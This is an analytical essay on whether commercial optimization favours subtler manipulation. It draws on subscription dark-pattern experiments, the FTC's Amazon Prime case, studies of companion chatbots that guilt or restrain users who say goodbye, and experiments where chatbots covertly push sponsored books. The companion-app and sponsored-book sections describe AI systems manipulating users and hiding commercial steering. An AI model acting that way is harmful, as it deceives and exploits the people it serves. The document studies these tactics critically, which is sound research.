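The mild version can be the better choice for the company only if it also counts lost goodwill. The aggressive screens drive away about 9.6 more visitors per 100, so losing a visitor would have to hurt the company as much as losing about 1.2 sign-ups. That is unlikely for a company that sells only the plan, since most of the people who leave would probably have refused anyway. A shop that makes the offer during checkout could lose more, because a visitor who leaves may abandon a full basket and not come back.

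Even if a company counted this backlash, it wouldn't choose the plain page. For every 100 people, the mild version gained 14 sign-ups over the control and lost only 1.5 visitors. To prefer the plain page, the company would need to count something the experiment didn't measure, such as cancellations and refunds once people saw the first charge.

The experiment probably understates how many real customers would leave, because people who have already spent ten minutes on a survey have a reason to finish it. It also measured how people felt about the screens, not whether they recognized them as manipulative. The line about not wishing to protect one's data was conspicuous, and some people may have understood its purpose without being bothered by it. The results therefore support a prediction that counting goodwill favors less annoying tactics. The second experiment offers more evidence on whether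 people also fail to notice those tactics.

### Small print beats the countdown

Luguri and Strahilevitz next tested tactics separately on 3,777 adults. Each person saw zero to three tactics, and the price after the free month was either $8.99 or $38.99 a month.

Hiding information was the most effective way of wording the offer. The page advertised a free month and put the price in small grey type at the bottom, which roughly doubled acceptance. Obstruction also worked well. To refuse, people had to go through "Other options" and sometimes further screens. Telling people that 1,657 other participants had accepted had a moderate effect, as did making them decline by choosing "I don't care about protecting my data or credit history."

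People who read that only three trial memberships remained and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds were no more likely to accept than people who saw a neutral offer.

A company choosing between the countdown and the grey type would therefore have picked the subtler tactic based on sign-ups alone. But users' resistance doesn't seem to be the reason. People who saw the false urgency were in a better mood than the control group, as were people who saw the hidden price. If the countdown had failed because people recognized and resented it, their mood should have been worse. The grey type may have won simply because it hid the price, which could have put people off, while the countdown gave them no good reason to sign up.

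The experiment's closest measure of recognition was a trick question. After making their choice, half of the participants read: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history ..." A third of them (33.4%) answered yes, which meant accepting the plan. Only half of those who accepted later reported having done so, so about one in six people who saw the question had signed up without realizing it. People who spent longer on the question were less interested in further research. They may have spotted the trick and resented it, but a badly worded question can also irritate people who don't suspect a trick.

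Price had little effect on acceptance, which was 19.8% at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that many people never expected to pay. Almost three-quarters said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month, though Strahilevitz suspects far fewer would have. A test that ends at sign-up can therefore make a page look harmless even if it relies on people forgetting to cancel.

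The tactics also worked better on people with less education. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among participants with no more than a high school diploma, but only from 17.8% to 22% among those with a degree. In the first experiment, after controlling for income and other characteristics, less educated people were more likely to accept under the mild version but not under the aggressive one. Heavy pressure may work on most kinds of people, while more of the sign-ups under lighter pressure come from those less able to see through it. A company that moved from the aggressive version to the mild one could then have fewer victims overall, but a larger share of them would have little education.

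### Users who are trying to protect themselves

Participants in both experiments had no particular reason to be on guard. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025), Matthew Kugler, Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra gave people a reason by asking them to make a video-streaming website's privacy settings as protective as possible. The researchers had built several dark patterns into those settings. Even people who understood the goal often gave up private information when the site used obstruction, preselected options, confusing wording or a layout that favored one choice.

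The researchers also found that nagging works by itself. Users almost certainly notice when a site keeps asking a question they have already answered, but some eventually agree just to end the interruptions.

Being on guard can fail because confusing wording hides what people are agreeing to, or because nagging and obstruction wear them down even when they understand. In both cases, users' vigilance puts little pressure on a company to find a subtler tactic. Vigilance still had some effect, since most people who saw an option to stop a company selling their data used it, and a substantial minority did so even when dark patterns made it harder.

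### What customers told Amazon

Amazon Prime is a membership that offers faster delivery, video and other benefits. In 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. That year the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon over how it enrolled members and how it let them cancel. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes many internal Amazon documents, but it presents only the FTC's side, and Amazon settled before a jury could decide most of the case.

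The FTC described a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout. Clicking a prominent orange button, labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" in one version, enrolled the shopper in Prime. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less conspicuous link such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), shoppers who clicked the button joined Prime even if they never completed their purchase. Amazon then charged a payment method it already had, either immediately or after a free trial.

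Many customers said they had never meant to join. When Amazon surveyed people who were cancelling between November 2018 and February 2019, some gave the reason "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime", though the public version of the complaint omits the percentage. Customer service staff also recorded why callers wanted to leave, and researchers collected customers' frustrations in a searchable database.

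The FTC described an Amazon analysis of how long customers who had joined Prime by accident took to call about it. Some had already paid twelve times. In an internal newsletter, employees explained that these customers had missed the renewal terms, received no reminders from Amazon, and hadn't checked their card activity. Each monthly charge gave them another chance to notice, but a charge from Amazon doesn't stand out to someone who shops there every week.

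The FTC and Amazon still disagreed about when Amazon's managers knew about this and how large they thought the problem was. The FTC alleged that the managers had known since at least 2016 that the checkout pages tricked people into joining. Its lawyer told the jury that Amazon had known of complaints since 2015, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. The lawyer also said that, by Amazon's estimate, more than 35 million people had enrolled without consent over seven years, according to Katten's *FTC’s Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus on Dark Patterns*. The court noted testimony from several Amazon employees that only a small number of customers had joined unintentionally, but it also cited an internal document that called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer".

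### What happened when Amazon tried clearer pages

The FTC alleged that in 2018 an Amazon team tested a clearer page on a small group of US customers. The team changed the orange button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the refusal link to "No Thanks", and moved the price and the automatic renewal out of the fine print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project.

Amazon judged that division largely by its number of subscribers. A separate design team studied customers' complaints and was judged partly by how many frustrations it eliminated. When the two groups met in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The designers wanted the change but had no authority over the Prime pages. Complaints reached people whose job was to act on them, but they didn't affect the number Amazon used to decide which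 page customers saw.

The designers took the dispute to a more senior executive in June 2019. He allegedly told the Prime division to improve the page as much as it could "while not hurting signups".

Staff tried again in 2020. They wrote in a memo that Amazon's approach had been "short sighted" because its experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members, and they proposed looking at trust and the value of the brand instead. In the score formula, they were asking the company to raise w, the share of later losses that its metric counts. Executives agreed to a trial. In September, Amazon added a "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and relabelled the enrolment button. Subscriptions fell again, and by November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals. In December the executives restored the old page.

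The public complaint doesn't give the size of either fall, and we can't infer from a fall alone how many of the missing subscribers would have joined by accident. Preventing accidental sign-ups lowers the total, but some people who wanted Prime may also have found a free trial less tempting than free shipping. Amazon's metric counted both groups equally as losses. According to one internal document, clearer pages would "right size" the membership to people who intended to join, but projects of this kind kept losing out to those that added members.

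The FTC also described ways to limit the backlash from customers who noticed they had been enrolled, without making the page any subtler. Amazon encouraged people who had joined unknowingly to use the benefits. Neil Lindsay, who ran Prime at the time, allegedly told designers that such people would see how good the programme was and stay. Someone who discovers the charge after a month of free deliveries may be less angry than someone who has received nothing for it. Another memo, from 2021, raised the possibility of giving some customers a simpler way to cancel while sending others down a longer path. That would have been targeting, though the FTC did not allege that Amazon did this.

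### A cancellation process nobody could miss

Amazon named its online cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to the FTC, the process launched in 2016. On a desktop, it had four pages and fifteen options and took six clicks, while joining took one or two. Clicking "End Membership" only started the process. The next pages reminded members of their benefits, offered other payment plans and repeatedly invited them to stay.

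Anyone who went through Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process, would have noticed the obstacles, yet it stayed in use for about seven years in the United States. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented, which helps to explain why Amazon kept it. By that measure, a member who cancelled angrily counted the same as one who cancelled calmly, even if Amazon also lost some of the angry member's shopping.

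Some of the people Iliad retained may not have realized that they were still members. Amazon's researchers found that customers sometimes left partway through because they thought they had already cancelled. The court also cited evidence that many people who started the process without finishing it used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Iliad therefore raised retention through both an obstacle that everyone could see and a misunderstanding that some people didn't notice. Amazon countered with evidence that consumers could readily find, understand and complete the process, and that other subscription services used similar ones.

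### How long correction took

By early 2021, Lindsay was worried about recent press attention and the chance that regulators in some countries would step in, according to a message he sent to a colleague. In March the FTC formally demanded information from Amazon, and in May executives met and decided to change both enrolment and cancellation. The FTC attributed the changes to pressure from European regulators and the FTC itself.

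Amazon changed its cancellation process later in the United States than in Europe. In 2021, responding to concerns from the European Commission, it relabelled a button in the process as "Continue to Cancel", so that people wouldn't think one click had ended their membership. The court found that the new label reached the United States only in October 2022. Amazon introduced a shorter, two-page process there in March 2023, about two years after the FTC's demand.

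Managers allegedly knew of the enrolment problem by 2016, nine years before the settlement. Customers' complaints mattered because the internal records of them became evidence in the case. But on the FTC's account, complaints alone did not get Amazon to keep a clearer page, and that changed only when regulators added a legal risk.

### What the court decided and what Amazon agreed to

On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, the court ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. It left three larger questions to the jury: whether the terms were clear and conspicuous, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. It also held that Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, another Prime executive, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved.

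The jury never answered those questions, because the two sides settled on the fourth day of the trial, which began on 22 September (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A spokesman said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*). No court has therefore found that Amazon's pages tricked people into joining, although the documents strongly suggest that someone at the company thought they did.

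Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. In its announcement, the FTC estimated that 35 million consumers had joined unwillingly or had trouble cancelling. The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and Amazon can no longer make people decline by clicking a button that says they don't want free shipping. It must clearly disclose the price and renewal terms, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to sign up.

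The settlement may be a weak deterrent. It comes to about $71 for each of the 35 million people, or roughly five and a half months of Prime at an earlier price of $12.99 a month. If the average affected person unwillingly paid for longer than that, Amazon's extra income from fees would have exceeded the settlement. This comparison leaves out legal costs, earlier refunds, the cost of providing the service and these members' additional shopping. It also assumes that all 35 million paid against their will. Still, the whole settlement equals about a tenth of the $25 billion that, by the FTC's figures, Prime fees brought in each year. A company that had foreseen this settlement in 2016 might still have kept the old page to gain nine years of additional subscribers.

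## Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people use them for longer. A user may say goodbye to the chatbot every day, much more often than they would cancel a subscription. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply to goodbyes and measured how long different replies keep people talking and which ones make people want to quit the app.

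Many people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, users typed something like "gtg" or "talk to you later" in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the app still has time to reply.

### What the apps replied

For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user in six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers independently judged which were manipulative.

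In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellness, operates as a public benefit corporation, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
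|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going", after a description of grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

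The researchers call the curiosity hook "fear of missing out". The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Some of these replies might be harmless in context. A friend could ask "Are you going somewhere?" out of interest. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, where a character who grabs the user's arm may be playing a part in a story that real users choose and enjoy.

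The audit also can't show that selection produced the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimization, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. A language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could imitate a clingy lover even if no one tuned it for engagement.

### How long people stayed

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each person then picked one of three goodbyes to send, and Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand, so that they wouldn't stay for the money.

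| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed after goodbye | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell (control) | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics beat the friendly farewell on all three measures. The hook, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people about six times as long as the friendly farewell and drew almost 16 times as many messages. The message ratio is so high partly because a friendly farewell gives people little to reply to.

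In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on having much of a relationship with the app.

In both experiments, people said goodbye because the instructions told them to. Someone who has decided to go to bed may be harder to keep in the chat, and some participants may have taken Jessie's reply as part of the task. These problems affect all the replies, so they cast more doubt on exactly how many seconds people stayed than on whether the hook kept them longer than the other replies did.

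### Curiosity and anger

After the chat, people rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers estimated how much of each tactic's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity helped explain why the hook increased time, messages and words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these increases. In the experiment that varied the length of the chat, people who got the hook expected to enjoy continuing about as much as people who got a plain goodbye, with both groups at roughly 57 out of 100.

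De Freitas and colleagues interpret the anger as reactance. Users can reassert their freedom to go by telling the chatbot off as well as by leaving at once. In the researchers' sample of conversations where people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, about a third of those who had received the restraint message objected to it, with answers such as "Are you threatening me?" One person told a companion that had claimed to exist solely for them, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

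An app that counts messages would record these answers as engagement. In the score formula, the gain when a user notices a tactic (h) could then exceed the gain when they miss it (g). If so, recognition would raise the score, and selection could favor messages that provoke people. This depends largely on what the app counts. Users wrote nearly as many words in response to restraint as to the hook (16.1 against 17.4), but they stayed more than half a minute longer after the hook.

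Some live products do seem to provoke their users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. The study found constant coaxing to keep talking, and some companions also baited users into arguments. It doesn't show that anyone tuned the companions to do this.

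The evidence that anger causes engagement is weaker than the evidence that the tactics cause it, because people were randomly assigned a message but not a level of anger. People also rated their anger after the conversation ended, so someone who had argued with Jessie for two minutes might have remembered being angrier than they were.

Many people stayed out of politeness. Across the sampled conversations, 43% of people answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving. After the restraint message, one person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Recognizing the manipulation may not reduce this politeness much, since people are used to being polite to someone who is making it hard to leave.

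Curiosity does seem to keep people engaged less when they perceive manipulative intent, according to a newer result that De Freitas reported in a talk announcement (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*, 2026). He calls this a "cognitive defense". The drop in engagement is the immediate loss that the first of the four conditions requires, and a company could see it in the length of a single conversation. Even a company that ignored quitting would therefore gain by making its app's hooks look less calculated. A question that follows naturally from the conversation, for example, might keep people longer than a stock line about one more thing.

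So the same optimization could push hooks towards subtlety while making other messages more provocative, especially if it rewarded messages instead of minutes.

### What makes people want to quit

The last experiment measured backlash. The researchers showed 1,137 US adults a short exchange from an invented companion app. The user wrote "I'm going to head off now", and the chatbot replied with either one of the five manipulative messages or "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated, out of 100, how much they would want to stop using the app (churn intent), how likely they would be to criticize it to others, and whether the company deserved to be sued.

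| Chatbot's reply | Churn intent | Would criticize the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye (control) | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Coercive restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

The hook and premature exit did not differ significantly from the plain goodbye on any of these three measures. Neglect and restraint did much worse on all of them.

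Some backlash also occurred outside the survey. After the earlier experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot of its reply on Reddit, where other people joined in. They described the chatbot as "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and several compared it to people who had treated them badly.

### Weighing extra seconds against churn

Together, the two experiments allow a rough calculation of which tactic would survive selection. Each tactic's score is its extra seconds over the control, minus k times its extra points of churn intent, where k is the number of seconds the company would give up to avoid one extra point. If the company ignores churn, k is 0 and the score is just the extra seconds.

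| Tactic | Extra seconds | Extra churn points | Score when k = 0.5 | Score when k = 1 | Score when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity hook | 81.9 | −2.7 | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Coercive restraint | 47.3 | 28.2 | 33 | 19 | −9 |
| Pressure to respond | 39.2 | 14.6 | 32 | 25 | 10 |
| Premature exit | 27.2 | 2.3 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| Emotional neglect | 25.8 | 24.4 | 14 | 1 | −23 |

The hook has the highest score for every value of k. Its slightly lower churn intent is probably due to chance, but with that difference set to zero, it would still score 82 for every k.

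The order of the other tactics does depend on k. Restraint comes second when the company ignores quitting. It falls behind pressure to respond when k reaches about 0.60 and behind premature exit at about 0.78. Pressure to respond falls behind premature exit at about 0.98. If a company didn't know about the hook, giving more weight to quitting would therefore move it from the tactic people punish most to one they hardly punish, much as predicted. A company that knew about the hook would choose it from the start, for reasons unrelated to backlash.

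A plain goodbye scores 0. It outscores neglect once k passes about 1.1, restraint at about 1.7, pressure at about 2.7 and premature exit at about 12, but it never outscores the hook.

A k of 0.78 is probably very low for a company that cares about losing users. Restraint keeps people about 20 seconds longer than premature exit. If a user would otherwise spend another 50 hours on the app, a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing that user outweighs those 20 seconds. Churn intent is 26 points higher with restraint, so restraint could be better for the company only if people's stated intent to quit barely predicts whether they do.

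But a company might not be able to measure such a small risk. An A/B test with a few hundred users in each group could usually detect a difference of 20 seconds. Detecting one extra departure in 8,000 would take millions of users and a much longer test. The company could therefore keep a tactic that loses it money because its tests detect only the gain.

The scores also rest on some shaky assumptions. The seconds and the churn points come from different groups of people, and the churn group only read about the app. Nobody trained a system on either measure. The two experiments also used different control messages, a friendly farewell for the seconds and a curt one for churn. That doesn't affect how the tactics compare with each other, but it may make them all look better than they should against an honest goodbye. If a friendly farewell had lowered churn intent by ten points, the hook would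 score below it once k passed about 11.

De Freitas has in effect advised companies to make this selection by hand. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), he urged them to reconsider whether to use these tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that took the second option would presumably drop restraint and neglect but keep the hook, and so have fewer angry users and longer conversations.

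The hook accounted for only 16% of the manipulative replies from the apps in the audit, while neglect accounted for 21%, even though neglect did worst at keeping people and second worst on churn intent. If the apps had spent years selecting for either engagement or low backlash, the hook should have been much more common. The apps may not have selected among farewells, or their regular users may react differently from the people in the experiments. Repeating the audit every year would help to settle this, since the prediction implies that hooks should replace neglect and restraint.

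### Whether people recognized the hook

The prediction concerns tactics that people don't recognize as manipulative, and the hook doesn't quite fit that description. People in the backlash experiment rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, but they mostly didn't hold the hook against the company.

In an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people "are actually not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. That may still be true during a conversation. The raters were reading someone else's exchange and answering questions about manipulation, which put them in the position of Campbell and Kirmani's observers, who were quicker than customers to suspect a salesperson. The people chatting with Jessie had to write a reply. In the sampled conversations, everyone who answered the hook showed curiosity,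 often with something like "Sure what is it?", and only 4% objected. But the researchers didn't ask them whether they felt manipulated, so those who didn't object may have missed the tactic or may not have minded it.

The ratings suggest why people might not mind. People who saw more manipulation in a message tended to report higher churn intent, including for the hook. Yet average churn intent was no higher for the hook than for the plain goodbye, so something else about the message must have offset the suspicion. The hook was friendlier than "Okay. That's all for now", and it offered something. An optimizer that accounts for backlash could keep a tactic that people recognize as manipulative, as long as it is pleasant enough. The mild subscription page, which doubled sign-ups and annoyed hardly anyone, may have worked the same way.

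If people tolerate the hook, one could also doubt that it is manipulation, since manipulation requires that they would object if they understood it. A friend who says "one more thing" at the door usually isn't manipulating anyone. De Freitas's newer result is some evidence that people do object, since they responded less when they perceived an intent to manipulate. A better test would be to tell some users that the app sends such lines to keep them from leaving, and see whether they still ask what the "one more thing" is.

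Each person in these experiments also saw the hook only once. A daily user might see it dozens of times and, if the promised "one more thing" is never worth hearing, might stop asking about it. The app would then need new hooks, or would have to deliver something interesting often enough to keep people curious.

### People who are attached to their companion

The participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, which may be why guilt had no effect. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that needy messages draw on people's motivation to care for someone in distress. A user who leaves therefore gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs them. De Freitas predicts that the more attached people are, the longer such messages will keep them. The experiment that varied chat length doesn't test this, because it used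 only the hook and compared 5-minute chats with 15-minute ones.

If De Freitas is right, emotional neglect could work poorly on strangers but well on people who have talked to the same companion for a year. Such users might recognize the plea as manipulative and stay anyway, as people do with a relative's guilt trips. Emotional neglect produced high churn intent in the survey, but that might not hold for these users, since quitting would mean losing the companion. Selection could then preserve fairly crude tactics for attached users while newer users got hooks.

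Participants in Chen and Hiniker's interviews described companions that begged for love and claimed to need care, and one that threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Such messages are easy to spot, but the interviews can't show how common they are because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences online. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes another overt case, an app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave the chat.

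Figures on actual quitting are scarcer. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 108 of the 439 people who answered a follow-up survey had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed. This doesn't settle whether the app's replies to goodbyes drive people away. If they drove many away, heavy users might be expected to quit first, because they probably received more of those replies, but people who like an app also use it more and stay longer whatever it says when they end a chat. To separate the effect of the replies from that of liking the app, a company would have to vary the replies at random among its regular users and count who was still there months later.

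## Chatbots that promote sponsored books

In the companion-app experiments, researchers chose the manipulative messages in advance. A shopping chatbot writes its own sales pitch, and its operator can tell it to push hard or to push without being noticed. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested both instructions in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, so their results give a rough idea of how much influence a persuader loses by trying not to be noticed.

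### Five ways to promote a book

The researchers registered their predictions and then ran two experiments. The 2,012 participants were US residents who regularly read ebooks. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software secretly chose a random fifth of the books it displayed to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

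Chance decided how the software promoted them:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of the results.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed five books at a time with the sponsored one first, but described them all neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly, and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
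- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
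| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first hardly changed that rate, and the difference between search and chat placement was not statistically significant. The way the chatbot described the books did affect people's choices.

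### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed bias then marked the books they thought the system favored. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that were sponsored, and participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

A low average could therefore mean that people missed the bias or that they reported bias but picked the wrong books. The main reason was that people missed the bias. People in the persuasion condition who noticed something identified the promoted books with 80.1% accuracy, and accuracy was still 68.0% under concealment. In the search condition it was 24.4%, little better than guessing, so many of the people there who reported bias had probably not spotted the promotion.

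More than three-quarters of the users targeted failed to notice even the blunt sales pitch, so it counts as a subtle tactic. Users' resistance therefore creates little selection pressure toward subtler influence.

The pitch didn't lower satisfaction either. People rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 in both the persuasion and chat placement conditions. A company that tuned its chatbot on such ratings would have had no reason to tone down the pitch.

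### Labels and debriefing

The warning and labels raised the share of people who noticed bias by 17.6 percentage points. The share of sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, but this may be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. If the 5.7-point estimate is right, the seller lost about one sponsored choice for every three additional people who noticed bias. Labels on sponsored blog posts and programmes also had little effect on people's intention to buy.

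Oddly, 60% of people reported no bias after reading a warning about it. The question may partly explain this, because someone who saw the labels might regard a labelled promotion as advertising rather than bias. The chatbots also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which could have made the label another selling point.

The researchers then offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their choices about as much as anyone else. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat placement and by a non-significant 1.2 points in search. In the persuasion condition,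 26 of 404 people switched from the book to the dollar and five did the reverse.

The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels from the start. They presumably learned something new from the debriefing, such as how hard the chatbot had tried to persuade them. In a real shop, this kind of regret might lead customers to return what they bought, but only if somebody told them what the chatbot had done.

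### An earlier experiment in which most people noticed

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) found that users noticed the steering much more than the title suggests. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They then said which they would want to buy. The chatbot had secret instructions to favor one of the novels subtly and without lying. When one user leaned towards *Norwegian Wood*, for example, the chatbot praised that choice and then said that many readers found *Kafka on the Shore* fascinating.

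About 61% of participants noticed the steering, and nearly all of them could tell which book the chatbot favored. The steering still influenced those who noticed it. Reversing its direction would have changed the choices of about 36% of all participants. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who hadn't noticed, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.09).

Several differences could explain why 61% noticed the steering here but only 14.6% noticed the concealed persuasion in 2026. Werner and colleagues told participants beforehand that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and offered a bonus for answering the questions about steering correctly. Favoritism is also easier to see with only two books, and this chatbot mentioned the favored book considerably more often than the other. The newer models may have been better at hiding their persuasion,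 but the two experiments differ too much to tell.

In both studies, noticing the steering had a small immediate effect on what people chose. The first of the four conditions, that people respond less to manipulation they recognize, therefore holds only weakly for these low-stakes choices. However, noticing was not randomized in the Murakami experiment, and people who paid closer attention to the chatbot may have been both more likely to notice the steering and more exposed to the chatbot's arguments.

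### How the models persuaded

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not tell the models which tactics to use, so two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed six ways of promoting a book and five ways of disparaging one. Three language models then checked every description for these tactics, and the researchers counted a tactic only when all three found it.

The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They also linked sponsored books to what the shopper had said they liked, as in "right up your alley". They discouraged interest in the alternatives with caveats, such as that a book was slow or not for everyone, and with flat, unappealing descriptions. They rarely gave demonstrably false praise.

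| Difference in treatment | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes | 65 points | 33 points |
| Hedging about the other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Describing the other books flatly | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra words about the sponsored book | 67 words | 29 words |

Disparaging the alternatives seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored book. Shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every other book and never about the sponsored one than when it treated them equally. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for appeals to the shopper's tastes. Superlatives had no measurable link with choices, but almost every pitch contained them, so there was little to compare. These are all correlations, and shoppers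 who were already keen on the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to be more enthusiastic about it.

Disparaging the other books could help a persuader stay unnoticed. Shoppers who haven't read those books can't easily tell an honest caveat from a tactical one, and a dull description makes a book seem dull. Yet when the researchers told the models to be subtle, the models cut back on the tactics that seemed to work best. Sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points, and changes in the eleven tactics statistically accounted for 11.8 of those points.

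### What concealment cost

Concealment cut sponsored choices by 20.5 points, from 61.2% to 40.7%, while the share of people who noticed bias fell by only 7.7 points, from 22.3% to 14.6%. This is the main evidence here against the prediction that optimization leads to subtler influence, because a seller who tuned its chatbot on sponsored choices would keep the blunt pitch.

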